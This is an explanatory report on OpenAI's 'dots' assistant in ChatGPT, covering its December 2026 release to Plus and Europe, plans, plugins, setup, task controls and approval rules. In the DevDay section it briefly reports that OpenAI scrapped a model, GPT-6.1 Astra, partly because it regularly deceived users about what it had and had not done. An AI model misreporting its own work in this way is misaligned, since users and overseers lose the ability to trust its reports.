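# OpenAI's Dots assistant and its December 2026 release to ChatGPT Plus and Europe

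## What are dots, and what did OpenAI release in December 2026?

A dot is a personal assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working on a user's tasks between conversations, using a computer in the cloud and any outside apps the user connects. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. Until then, using one on a personal account generally required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. In the same announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI extended dots to the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK and Switzerland. Pro subscribers there had lacked access since the September launch because OpenAI needed more time for regulatory approvals.

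Plus subscribers pay nothing extra for dots, but they must be at least 18. OpenAI calls the Plus release "worldwide", meaning every region where it supports dots. The rollout is gradual, as Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) points out, so a subscriber who looked on the first day may not have found a dot.

### Agents, dots and ordinary conversations

In the AI industry, an agent is an AI system that can use software to carry out multi-step tasks, as well as answer questions. If someone asks a plain chatbot about cheaper internet service, it replies with text, such as a list of providers or a draft letter to the current one. An agent can also open the providers' websites, compare the offers and fill in a form.

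People in the technology industry had been promising this for some time. Newton (2026), in *OpenAI connects the Dots*, cites a November 2023 blog post in which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted that people would soon tell a device in everyday language what they wanted done, instead of switching between apps. Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, blames the wait since then on the limits of chatbots, which had short memories, could not learn and lacked some basic capabilities.

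A user gives a dot a goal and some context, and the dot can keep working after the conversation ends. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, the model responds only when the user writes. OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot* gives the example of a dot that gathers data and customer feedback for a slide presentation, looks into what changed, and updates the slides as new information comes in. The dot starts with the information about the user already in ChatGPT's memory. The user decides what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

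Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reported at the launch that users name their dot, pick its shape and color (one of OpenAI's samples is green and looks like a frog), and can reach it from ChatGPT and the workplace apps Slack and Microsoft Teams.

Dots overlap with other parts of ChatGPT, which already had features that could carry out tasks. Its Work mode can operate a browser and produce spreadsheets, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run for long stretches on remote servers. On the day dots launched, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* also announced automations that start when something changes in a connected app. For these automations, the user has to describe in advance what ChatGPT should follow and what it should do with each update. A dot can take a looser and more lasting assignment, such as keeping track of a project, and do much of the planning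 itself.

OpenAI calls this "proactive", which here means starting or proposing work without a new request from the user. The December announcement gives several everyday examples. A dot might notice an unexpected increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal. Or it might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, check the store's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. In the television example, the dot can look for the saving unasked, but it needs the user's consent before it contacts the store.

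These examples come from OpenAI, and they show what the company intends more than what users can count on. There is a little independent testimony. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a dot on a phone more or less at random, after long being skeptical of agents, and then receiving useful notifications without typing anything else. This is one reporter's experience, but it matches what OpenAI means by "proactive".

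By default, a dot works on a virtual machine on OpenAI's servers, so it can carry on while the user's laptop is shut. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) says each dot "has its own computer", and the release notes specify a cloud computer. Creating a dot does not by itself put an agent in charge of the user's own screen and files. The summary above Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), in Fortune, is therefore likely to mislead when it describes dots completing tasks "on your computer". The confusion is understandable, since Forlini's September article called dots "desktop agents" and users at launch had to create their dot in ChatGPT's desktop app or in a desktop browser.

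### From DevDay to December

OpenAI introduced dots on September 29, 2026, at DevDay, its annual conference in San Francisco, along with more than 20 other products and features. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) describes dots as the company's biggest consumer bet. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. At DevDay, executives assured people that dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its makers and users intend.

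The first users were adults on Pro and on Business Premium, the more expensive of two kinds of seat that OpenAI sells to small and medium-sized companies. Large organizations on the Enterprise plan got a beta version, off by default. OpenAI rolled out access gradually and only in eligible markets, which for Pro excluded the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. It is less clear whether Business Premium customers in Europe also had to wait. In the release notes, the exclusion applies only to Pro, but Forlini reported in September that dots were not available in those regions at all, and OpenAI wrote in its December post about expanding there "across plans".

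Over the next two months OpenAI added features for people who already had dots. According to its release notes, it began a beta test on October 28 that let Pro users in the US exchange text messages with their dot, and on November 13 it gave them ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature. The notes also contain the first hint of a wider release. On November 19, OpenAI started moving Pro users and "a small group of eligible Plus users" to a redesigned mobile app with a tab for the dot. The next day Dent (2026) reported in Engadget, in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, that the company was testing dots themselves with selected subscribers on the $20 Plus plan. The general release followed less than two weeks later.

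According to OpenAI's help page, dots switched on by default for Enterprise customers on November 18, 2026, unless an administrator opted out. The December 2 announcement already describes them as on by default for Enterprise. Ortiz gives the date as January 13, 2027, but that is when the free trial period for those customers ends.

OpenAI gave two reasons for starting with its most expensive plans. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Ortiz that dots need a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people actually use them. In a December 1 briefing, the company put more weight on the second reason, telling reporters, including Forlini, that Pro subscribers were eager early adopters who had helped make dots more reliable and capable. But OpenAI also credits efficiency gains for the Plus release, which suggests that cost had been a real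 constraint.

OpenAI's pitch for dots changed with the audience. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* called them "always-on agents", and Newton's column presented them as more business-focused than other agents on the market. By December, OpenAI was calling them "personal assistants", and its announcement opened with household bills, apartment hunting and shifts at a volunteer event before turning to office work.

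### Which plans include a dot

The table lists the plans that include dots as of early December 2026. The Plus price comes from OpenAI's help page for that plan, and the Business prices come from its pricing page. The dates, regions and ages come from its release notes, help page and December announcement.

| Plan | Price | Access to dots | Regions | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $20 a month | December 2, 2026, after a November test with selected subscribers | Supported regions worldwide, including the EEA, the UK and Switzerland | 18 |
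| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 a month, depending on usage allowance | September 29, 2026; December 2 in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland | Same as Plus | 18 |
| Business Standard | $20 a month per seat on annual billing, $25 on monthly billing | By December 2, 2026 | Supported ChatGPT regions | Workspace eligibility rules apply |
| Business Premium | $100 a month per seat on annual billing, $125 on monthly billing | September 29, 2026 | Supported ChatGPT regions | 18 at launch |
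| Enterprise | By contract | Beta from September 29, 2026, off by default; on by default from November 18 | Excludes workspaces that keep their data or processing in the United Arab Emirates | Workspace eligibility rules apply |

Eligible Edu and Healthcare workspaces, the versions of ChatGPT for schools and medical organizations, have dots on the same default terms as Enterprise. Business seats are for teams of 2 to 200 people, so Plus is the cheapest way for an individual to get dots, at a fifth of the previous entry price.

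Dots come at no extra cost, but their use is limited. A person on a Business Standard seat can create one personal dot, and OpenAI's pricing page lists the current allowance for dots on Business plans as "extended usage for a limited time". At launch, OpenAI similarly left dots out of customers' usage allowances for the first month and promised terms for each plan afterwards. Subscribers who judge a dot's value by how much it does in December may find that the allowance changes later.

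People on the free version of ChatGPT do not get a dot, and neither do subscribers to Go, the paid plan below Plus. Altman has said this will change eventually, telling reporters at DevDay to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Newsroom America relays the remark from Newton's reporting in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The December announcement gives no date for such a product. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offers its own personal agent, Muse, for free in the markets where it operates.

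### What else arrived on December 2

OpenAI shipped three additions along with the wider access:

- Dots can now sign in to websites, with the user's permission, using logins saved in ChatGPT's own Password Manager or in the separate password app 1Password.
- Plus subscribers in the US got ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot check out at an online store once the user has approved the purchase.
- The new mobile layout went out to Plus and Pro users generally, with a tab for dots and an activity view for following, stopping or redirecting their background work.

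Some of the features OpenAI announced that day are not yet available. According to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026), dots will get their own email addresses, so a user can copy one in on a scheduling thread and have it find a time that suits everyone. OpenAI is also working on dots that can join meetings, take notes, answer the user's questions privately and begin follow-up work before the meeting ends.

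## How does a dot keep working between conversations?

A dot's computer is in the cloud, so the dot can keep working after the user closes ChatGPT. It has a browser and access to the apps the user has connected, and it can start some work without a new message. It is less clear what makes a dot start at a particular moment, though similar ChatGPT features offer some clues.

### The cloud computer and the connected apps

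The dot's computer is a virtual machine, software on a server that behaves like a separate computer. It runs Linux, an operating system common on servers, according to *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees's MacStories account of the first days with a dot. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that the user can open this computer at any time to see what the dot is doing. At first, the dot can't access anything outside this computer. Voorhees's dot asked for access to other tools only when a task needed them, and Voorhees found the pace of the requests comfortable.

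A computer helps an agent do work that lasts for days because the agent can save files there and return to them. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* cites this as a big reason OpenClaw, an earlier agent, felt different from a chatbot. People ran OpenClaw on a laptop they left on or on a rented server. OpenAI supplies the computer for a dot and keeps it running.

Plugins connect the dot to outside services. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch post, says more than 4,000 apps are available, but a dot can use only those its user connects. Each plugin also determines what the dot can do in an app. For example, the iCloud Mail plugin lets it search and read mail, manage drafts and send messages, while the iCloud Calendar plugin lets it find, create and change events.

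Even a catalog of thousands of plugins can lack an app someone depends on. OpenAI added plugins for iCloud Calendar and Mail only in late October. In *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting*, Voorhees describes using Google Calendar more until then, despite disliking it, mainly because it took too much effort to get Codex or the dot to work with iCloud calendars.

Dots can also reach services by operating their websites through a browser on the cloud computer, as oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese summary of the December release, explains. A dot can therefore look at prices on an internet provider's website or an apartment-listing site without a plugin for either.

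The dot uses the goal and ChatGPT's memory to determine what to look for, and the memory saves the user from briefing a separate app. For an apartment search, Keverenge suggests giving the dot a budget and a list of must-haves. It can then check listings and contact the user when it finds a match.

### What sets a dot going

A language model takes in text, produces a response and stops until the next request, so a dot that watches something for weeks needs other software to run the model again. During a conversation, the user's message triggers each run. Between conversations, a timer or a signal that something has changed could do so. OpenAI's launch post describes dots as able to work toward a user's goals 24 hours a day, which probably means that they can start at any hour, not necessarily that the model runs without a break.

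ChatGPT Work, the mode for long tasks, already uses both kinds of prompt. Its scheduled tasks can run once, repeat on a schedule, respond to an event or monitor something over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. In August 2026, OpenAI let these tasks use webhooks, automatic messages that one online service sends to another when something changes. For instance, a task can start when a Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel, without ChatGPT having to keep checking.

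It is reasonable to guess that dots use similar mechanisms, because Riley writes that the company's dots start investigating right away when someone reports a bug in OpenAI's own Slack. That suggests Slack notifies them, since checking every few hours would be too slow. Many websites send no such notifications, so a dot watching apartment listings would presumably have to revisit them at intervals.

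A dot can also look for useful work when it has no assignment, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research, it has read-only access to the user's apps, so it can search an inbox or a calendar but cannot send a message or change an event.

If the dot finds something in its research, it can propose a next step. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's launch demos, which shows the whole cycle. In the demo, a user is still at work at dinnertime. The dot looks at the user's calendar and offers two food delivery options with their prices. After the user chooses one, the dot prepares the order but doesn't place it until the user approves.

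Riley also gives a less polished example from an early tester outside OpenAI, who had forgotten to bill a publication. The tester's dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. As in the demo, the dot did the reading and preparation on its own and stopped before doing anything that would affect someone else.

### The internet bill, step by step

In its December announcement, OpenAI gives the internet bill one line, saying that the dot catches an unexpected increase and looks for a better deal. The other steps have to be inferred from what OpenAI and reporters have described in other cases.

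1. Getting the job (inferred). Keverenge presents this as a standing assignment, in which the user tells the dot to watch the bill. OpenAI lists it among the ways dots help "before you ask", so a dot might also take up the matter after coming across a bill during its own research.

2. Watching (inferred). OpenAI's example does not specify where the dot finds the bill. The likeliest source is an email in a connected inbox, since Keverenge describes connecting an inbox for the similar task of checking whether a recent purchase has gone on sale. The dot might instead check the provider's website, if the user has let it sign in there.

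3. Detecting the increase (documented, but without the details). To find an unexpected increase, the dot has to compare the new amount with earlier bills or with the price the user agreed to pay. OpenAI gives no threshold. A rise of $2 might not count, and it is unclear how a dot would treat a larger one that the user knew was coming, such as the end of a first-year discount. Either the arrival of the bill or a timed check could start the comparison.

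4. Looking for a better deal (documented, but without the details). The dot would probably use its browser to compare prices on providers' public websites. To find offers that apply, it would need the user's address and current internet speed, which might be in the bill or in ChatGPT's memory. If nobody had asked for the search, the read-only rule for proactive research would apply to the dot's app connections.

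5. Reporting back (inferred). Dots send their users updates and questions. Judging by the dinner demo, the user would receive a few options with prices, ideally next to the old and new amounts on the bill.

6. Stopping for the user (inferred, with good support). OpenAI's example ends with the search and does not mention calling the provider or switching to another one. In the television example beside it, the dot needs approval before it starts a refund request, and the dinner and invoice cases stop at a similar point. Canceling an internet contract is a bigger step than any of these, so the dot should ask first. The exact boundary also depends on the user's Custom Rules.

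If the user turns down the offers, the dot presumably goes back to watching the bill. The dot's profile in the mobile app lists what it is monitoring, and the user can remove the task there.

### Reaching the user's own computer

A dot needs permission to open files and apps on its user's own computer. Voorhees clicked on the dot and gave it access to a Mac, which it could then use alongside its cloud computer. The ChatGPT app has to be open on that Mac. If the user closes the app, the dot presumably loses access to the local files but can continue any work that needs only its cloud computer.

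Voorhees could connect only one Mac to the dot at a time and had to authorize access from that Mac. This caused trouble because Voorhees has a Mac Studio on a desk, two Mac minis that run scripts, and a laptop for working elsewhere. When Voorhees was at a coffee shop and wanted the dot to update a script on a Mac mini, Voorhees had to connect to the mini remotely, authorize the dot there, and then switch back to the laptop. This might not work on bad Wi-Fi.

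Voorhees described this limit on October 2, three days after the launch. It is unclear whether OpenAI has lifted it since, so anyone with several computers should test remote access before relying on it.

In ChatGPT Work on the desktop, each new task runs either on the user's computer or in the cloud. Latent Space found that local tasks did not appear on the web or in the mobile app and could not yet be moved to the cloud. A dot runs in the cloud even when it is using a Mac, so its conversation is the same on every device.

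### One dot, one long thread

Each person can have one personal dot, and according to OpenAI's help page, the same limit applies to each member of an organization. The dot has a single conversation, which gets very long if someone works with it all day. In October, ChatGPT's search did not cover this conversation, so Voorhees had to scroll back to find things from a few hours earlier. Several large projects at once also become hard to follow because their messages are mixed together.

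Voorhees expected OpenAI to defend the limit by pointing to the model behind dots, GPT-6 Astra, which is a strong generalist and reduces the need for specialized agents. But that argument doesn't cover people who might want separate dots for work and personal tasks, or for two big projects. Voorhees came away from DevDay thinking that the limit had more to do with server capacity, since OpenAI has so many users and was not yet counting dots against their subscriptions. This is an impression, but it fits what Altman told Ortiz about how much computing power dots need.

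OpenAI plans to let users control more than one dot. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in September that this would be possible soon, and the company told Voorhees that it was planned for the future. Voorhees would like a head dot that coordinates others, each with its own project and documents.

For now, users can keep the thread manageable by moving larger jobs out of it. When an idea grew into a full project, Voorhees started a separate thread in Codex and left the dot to manage it. This worked reliably, though Voorhees had done it only a couple of times. Users can also put a piece of the dot's writing into a Space, a shared document where they can work with colleagues and keep asking ChatGPT questions, but Voorhees found Spaces a bit buggy.

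ChatGPT Work is the more natural choice for a large job that does not involve programming. According to Android Authority's report on its launch, it breaks complex tasks into smaller steps, can run for hours and has Codex built in. OpenAI also directs people to Work from its page on ChatGPT agent, an older feature it has retired. But Voorhees's experience is with Codex, so it is less certain how well a dot can supervise a job in Work.

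Moving a job may also use more of the plan's allowance. According to oaoage, work that starts in Codex or ChatGPT Work counts toward the plan's limits at the normal rate, while OpenAI has temporarily extended the allowance for dots.

### Ways to reach a dot

The table separates the channels that work as of early December 2026 from those OpenAI has only announced.

| Channel | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
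| ChatGPT on the web, desktop and mobile | Works now | Any plan that includes dots |
| Voice calls in ChatGPT | Works now | For talking through ideas or giving directions |
| Slack | Works now | Available since launch |
| Microsoft Teams | Works now | Available since launch |
| Apple CarPlay | Works now, according to oaoage | Lets a user call on the dot from the car |
| Text messages through iMessage or RCS | Preview | Eligible Pro subscribers in the US |
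| The dot's own email address | Announced | For copying a dot in on a thread, such as one about scheduling |
| Help during meetings | Announced | Notes, private answers and follow-up work |

The CarPlay entry has less evidence behind it than the others because it comes from one small site's summary. That summary also omits Teams, which *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) and other reports list as part of the launch.

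A dot keeps its context across channels. Riley notes that someone can start a project in ChatGPT and pass it to a team in Slack without explaining it again. The dot can also send the first message, which is useful for long-running tasks. For example, if a user has asked it to watch a product, it can text them when the price drops.

Texting arrived after launch, although OpenAI's Japanese launch post lists it beside ChatGPT, Slack and Teams. Capelouto reported on the same day that it was still to come, and the US preview began a month later. It works through iMessage on iPhones and through RCS, a newer standard than SMS, in Google Messages on Android. The dot can send photos and voice notes as well as text, according to Sood (2026), in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*.

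Voorhees set up texting in less than a minute by entering a phone number and a verification code. The ChatGPT app already gave access to the same dot, but text messages need very little bandwidth, so they should get through on a weak cellular signal. The dot's phone number works only for texting, and Voorhees could not start a voice chat with it.

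## How do users set up a dot, connect apps and manage tasks?

Creating a dot is quick, and new users can connect apps later. Deciding which accounts to connect takes more thought, as does keeping track of the dot once it is working on several tasks.

### Checking the account and workspace

A Plus subscriber has to create the dot in their personal ChatGPT workspace. A workspace is a separate area with its own chats and settings, and one login can cover more than one. Someone who uses ChatGPT at work may also have an employer's workspace, where the company's plan and its administrator's settings determine whether a dot is available.

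Other people have two separate ChatGPT accounts. On October 30, OpenAI began letting users of its phone apps stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them in Settings. Each account keeps its own chats, memory, settings and subscription, so a dot created in one presumably won't show up in the other, and someone who switches often could easily think it had vanished.

Location is harder to check because, as Thesis9 points out, OpenAI has not published a full list of the countries where it supports dots. A Plus subscriber in a country OpenAI hasn't named may not be able to tell whether dots are unavailable there or just haven't arrived yet.

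### Creating and naming the dot

OpenAI recommends starting on the dots page of ChatGPT's website, in a desktop browser. According to Thesis9, the desktop app also works, including on Windows. On a phone, the user needs the latest iPhone or Android app and can look for a Dot tab or for Dots in the sidebar. OpenAI does not support dots in phone web browsers.

The user then gives the dot a name and a look. The dot starts from ChatGPT's memory, so a long-time ChatGPT user may have little to explain, but a new subscriber or anyone who keeps memory off will have to give it more background.

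OpenAI's 15-minute walkthrough for this stage, "Personalize your dot", covers giving the dot context, setting expectations and using feedback to improve its work. The user can also write Custom Rules, which set what the dot may do alone and what it must ask about first.

### When the dot does not appear on Plus

A Plus subscriber who can't find the dot can check that they are in the right account and the personal workspace, update the app, and then open the dots page directly. If the dot still doesn't appear, the most likely reason is the gradual rollout, and the subscriber can only wait. OpenAI has not given a date by which every eligible Plus account will have one.

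OpenAI asks people to contact its support team if a dot has disappeared, if they see an error, or if they believe they should already have access. The last case is much harder for users to judge than a disappearance, because an eligible account without a dot looks the same whether something is wrong or the rollout hasn't reached it yet.

Subscribers who downgrade from Pro to Plus can keep their dot, with Plus usage limits, if the rollout has reached their Plus account. If it hasn't, OpenAI pauses the dot, Thesis9 reports.

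### Connecting an app

A new dot can do some useful things with no apps connected, such as turning a transcript the user gives it into show notes. Users can reasonably wait to connect apps until the dot asks for access to something.

The dot will be much less help with household business if it doesn't have access to the relevant information, though. Email and calendar are the obvious first connections. Thesis9 lists Google, Microsoft and iCloud accounts as options for these, and Google Drive for files. Users can also choose which plugins the dot may use, including ones for health and finances. This suggests someone could connect an app to ChatGPT and still keep the dot from using it.

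ChatGPT's menus use "app" and "plugin" for related things. OpenAI's general help page about apps defines an app as the link to an outside service, such as Google Drive or Slack. A plugin is a package that can contain apps, skills (instructions for a particular kind of work) or both. The user installs the plugin, then connects an account if an app inside it requires a login. A plugin can therefore appear on the installed list before ChatGPT can read anything through it.

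The steps below come from that page and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. They apply to ChatGPT in general, and a dot uses the same plugins.

1. Choose the plugin. The user opens Settings, selects Plugins and picks the one that includes the app. Very old versions of the phone app may show Apps instead of Plugins.

2. Install and connect it. The user selects "Install plugin" if that button appears, and then "Connect" if ChatGPT asks for it. Installing may start the connection automatically. Some apps need no personal login, and in a company workspace an administrator may already have set up the connection.

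3. Sign in to the right account. This should be the account that already has the information the dot needs. If someone connects a personal Google account, ChatGPT still can't open files that only their work account can see.

4. Review the access requested. The outside service shows a screen listing what ChatGPT wants to use. Some providers bundle related services into one request, so it is worth reading the whole list.

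5. Finish any further authorization. At work, the administrator of the Google or Microsoft account may have to approve the connection too, and that may be a different person from the one who runs the company's ChatGPT workspace.

When a user connects Google apps, ChatGPT requires every permission it requests for each selected app, even though the permissions screen lets the user leave some out. If the user leaves one out, ChatGPT displays a message that it needs them all, and the user has to try again and choose "Select all". The user can still choose which apps to connect, such as Calendar without Gmail.

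The calendar plugin can check availability and create events, according to OpenAI's page about plugins for ChatGPT Work. Someone who wants a dot to look at the calendar but never add to it would have to set that limit in ChatGPT. The settings there control when ChatGPT asks before it uses an app. They don't change the access that the user granted when connecting the app.

Some apps accept more than one account. To add a second, the user returns to the plugin in Settings and selects "Connect another account", if the option appears. ChatGPT may then use the wrong account, so OpenAI suggests naming the account in the request where the app supports it. For a recurring task, the name belongs in the original instruction, because the user won't be there each time to correct a wrong choice.

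If a connection stops working or lacks a permission, the user selects "Reconnect", picks the account again and reviews any new access ChatGPT requests. Reconnecting one account does not update the others.

### Disconnecting an app

To disconnect an account, the user opens the plugin in Settings, finds the account under Connected accounts and chooses "Disconnect" from its menu. If there is no such list, the option is under Connection or in the plugin's own menu. ChatGPT then loses all future access through that account.

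Disconnecting one account leaves other accounts for the same app connected, and a connection managed by an employer may also remain. Someone who has linked two Gmail accounts must disconnect both to end ChatGPT's access to Gmail. Uninstalling a plugin is quicker, but it can disconnect every account linked through it, including any the user wanted to keep, so OpenAI advises reading the warning before confirming.

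Information that ChatGPT has already taken from an app remains after the user disconnects it, in existing and archived conversations, saved files, ChatGPT's summary of its memory about the user and any other saved memories. The user has to delete these one by one. For example, if a dot has copied figures from a bank email into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet remains after the user disconnects the inbox. Disconnecting also would not reverse anything the dot did in the app, such as sending a message or adding an event.

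Users should also check the outside service, which may have its own page for unlinking ChatGPT. Removing any task that relied on the account makes sense too, since a dot can't, for example, compare new bills with old ones without access to the inbox where they arrive.

### Giving a first task

OpenAI's help page suggests starting with a whole project. Besides the slide presentation, its examples are writing social posts from an interview transcript and improving an app. The dot carries the user's edits across the drafts of the posts, and it writes and tests the code for the app.

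The apartment search from the December announcement is probably a better first task for most people. It needs no connected account, the user can quickly see whether the listings fit, and a bad result does no harm. Rearranging the shifts at a volunteer event, another of OpenAI's examples, is riskier because a mistake would affect other people before the user has learned how the dot handles instructions.

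A first instruction should give the goal, the limits and when the dot should get in touch. "Find me an apartment" gives only the goal. The user could add two neighborhoods, a maximum rent and a move-in month, and ask to hear only about listings that meet all three criteria.

Some recurring jobs don't need a dot. Since August, OpenAI has let even free users create up to three active scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, each running at most once a day. Users can also share a task with someone, who gets an independent copy and connects their own apps. A scheduled task may suit a person who wants one job done the same way every time. A dot makes more sense when the job is likely to change or overlaps with other tasks the user has given it.

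### The redesigned mobile app

The redesigned ChatGPT phone app makes the dot easier to find. A bar along the bottom of the screen now holds shortcuts to the main features, including a tab for the dot. Everything else is under a tab called More.

According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just redesigned its mobile app*, the new version has a house icon labeled Home and four circles labeled More at the bottom of the screen. Users who don't see them can update the app and look in Settings for a switch called "New ChatGPT design".

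Users can change the shortcuts in the tab bar by opening More, pressing and holding the feature they want, choosing "Pin to tab bar" and picking an existing shortcut to replace. Someone who mainly uses ChatGPT for its dot can use this to keep the dot one tap away.

Business customers very probably received the redesign along with Plus and Pro, though reports differ. AlternativeTo's *ChatGPT adds Dots to paid plans and refreshes mobile app* (2026) includes Business, as do Thesis9 and TechRadar. Ortiz mentions only Plus and Pro, as does Bonifacic (2026) in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, but both wrote at the time of the announcement and neither says that OpenAI left Business out. TechRadar's guide dates from December 7, after the rollout had begun. Business users can check by looking for the switch in Settings on their phones.

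### Following and correcting the work

The activity view, which OpenAI is rolling out with the December release, shows the dot's background work in one place. According to Thesis9, it covers what the dot is working on, what it has finished and what it is watching. Previously, users had to piece much of that together from the dot's one long conversation.

Users may want to check the list of things the dot is watching even when nothing seems wrong, because quiet tasks are easy to forget. Unlike a weekly report, a watch on a product's price may produce no alerts for months, and the user may have bought the product elsewhere by then.

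The user can give feedback at any point by replying to the dot, which OpenAI says learns how its user likes to work. The most useful feedback states its scope. "Too long" could refer to one summary or to every summary from now on, and a dot that misinterprets this will repeat the mistake while the user is away.

Users can change a task that is already under way by redirecting it from the activity view or sending the new instruction in the conversation. For example, if the dot is searching for apartments in one part of town and the user gets a job in another, the user can redirect the search without waiting for it to finish.

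A task that seems stuck may be waiting for approval. In ChatGPT Work, a task triggered by an app pauses when it reaches an action that needs approval, and continues after the user reviews the action. Dots also wait for approval before certain actions, so users should check for an unanswered request before restarting a task.

The daily limit is another possible cause, since a busy Plus user can reach it even with OpenAI's temporary increase. Thesis9 reports that the user can then keep chatting with the dot, but the dot can't start new tasks in other threads until the limit resets.

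### Stopping, pausing and deleting

Several controls bring work to an end, and they leave different things behind.

| What the user does | What ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a task in the activity view | That piece of background work | The dot and its other tasks |
| Removes a task from the list on the dot's profile | The dot's monitoring for that task | The dot, its conversation and the connected apps |
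| Pauses the dot | The dot's own work, until the user resumes it | The dot's information; separate Work, Codex and scheduled tasks may keep running |
| Deletes the dot | Access to the dot, permanently; its own saved memories, which OpenAI begins deleting | The main conversation, in the archive; separate Work and Codex chats |
| Disconnects an app account | ChatGPT's future access through that account | Conversations, files and memories; any other connected accounts |

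Stopping a task is the right choice when one task has gone wrong and the rest are fine. Stopping it can't unsend an email the dot has already sent, so the user should also check what the dot did before it stopped.

Pausing is better when the user goes on vacation or wants time to look into activity they don't understand. The option is in the menu on the dot's profile. Scheduled tasks and work the dot already started in ChatGPT Work or Codex can continue during a pause, so the user may still get results. To halt everything, the user has to pause the dot and then stop those tasks individually.

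Deleting a dot is a poor way to fix unwanted behavior it has learned. The user can't undo the deletion, and a replacement starts without the old dot's context. Each person can have only one personal dot, so the user can't try a new one before deleting the old one. A user who corrects the dot, or pauses it while deciding what to do, can still delete it later.

### An example from connection to pause

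This invented example uses the controls described above. Ana, a piano teacher with a Plus subscription, sometimes misses emails from parents who want to move or cancel lessons, and she wants help with these changes.

Ana has two Google accounts, one for teaching and one for everything else. She opens Settings, installs the Gmail and Google Calendar plugins and signs in with the teaching account, since the parents write to that address and the lessons are in its calendar. She reads the list of permissions and approves them all. She leaves Google Drive unconnected because this job doesn't need it.

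She then tells the dot that every Friday at 4 p.m. it should compare next week's lessons in her calendar with the past week's email from parents, and send her a list of the lessons that a parent wants to move or cancel. She also tells it not to reply to anyone or change the calendar. The Gmail plugin can find messages and pull out details, and the calendar plugin can check her availability, so they can do this job. Ana could have asked for an alert whenever a parent wrote, but she teaches most afternoons and would rather deal with everything at once.

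Only three of the five entries in the first list are useful. The other two are a music shop's advertisement for discounted lessons and a cancellation that Ana answered on Tuesday. She tells the dot to leave out businesses and any message she has already answered. She also asks it to put the current lesson time next to the one the parent has requested, and to apply all these changes every Friday. Then she checks the activity view to make sure there is still only one weekly task, in case the dot has treated her correction as a second one.

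The following Friday's list will show whether the dot has understood. Ana should compare it with her inbox at least once, because the list could leave out a parent's message even if every entry is correct, and missed cancellations are the problem she wanted to solve.

In late December she stops teaching for two weeks and doesn't want the reports. She opens the dot's profile and pauses the dot. She also looks through her scheduled tasks, because if the dot set up the Friday check as a separate task, that task might still run. Her Google accounts can stay connected over the break. If she later stopped using the dot, she would disconnect the teaching account from both plugins and have to delete the old lists herself.

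When she returns, she resumes the dot and asks for a list right away, because the dot may not go back over the Fridays it missed and some parents will have written during the break.

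## When does a dot need permission to act, sign in or pay?

A dot can usually look things up and prepare work without asking. It needs the user's consent before it does something that affects other people or is hard to undo, such as sending an email or buying something. Website logins and payments have their own approval steps.

### Default rules, Custom Rules and the check before acting

OpenAI sets default rules for every dot, and the user can add Custom Rules. OpenAI also has what it calls "a separate check before dots act". Connected apps have permission settings too.

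| Layer | Who sets or runs it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Default rules | OpenAI | What any dot may do alone, such as reading connected apps during its own research |
| Custom Rules | The user | What this dot may do alone and what it must ask about first |
| App permissions | The user, or an employer at work | When ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes something in a connected app |
| Check before acting | OpenAI | The particular action the dot is about to take |

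The word "separate" suggests the check doesn't rely on the dot's judgment. That would be useful, because a dot that has misunderstood its user will probably also misjudge whether its next step is safe. The check is presumably automatic, since dots act at all hours and OpenAI's staff could not review every action.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which covers connected apps in general, is the best guide to which controls take priority. If a user has told ChatGPT to stop asking about certain actions, that saved approval does not override an employer's restrictions, the limits of the connected account or OpenAI's safety protections. Custom Rules very likely work the same way. If so, a user could write a rule that makes a dot more cautious than the default, but not one that turns off OpenAI's check.

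Even if a user lets the dot send routine emails without asking, the check should stop the dot or ask the user before it emails a tax return to an address it found on a website, because OpenAI lists sharing sensitive financial information among the actions that may need additional review.

ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive action without asking the user to approve it, so a task can fail even if the user would have agreed to the action.

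The table below gives examples from OpenAI's announcements and release notes, and from reporters' accounts of dots.

| Action | Does the dot need to ask? |
|---|---|
| Search a connected inbox during its own research | No, unless the user has set that app to "Always ask" |
| Compare prices on public websites | No, judging by OpenAI's examples |
| Prepare an invoice or a food order | No |
| Send the invoice or place the order | Yes |
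| Add an event to a connected calendar at the user's request | Depends on the calendar's permission setting |
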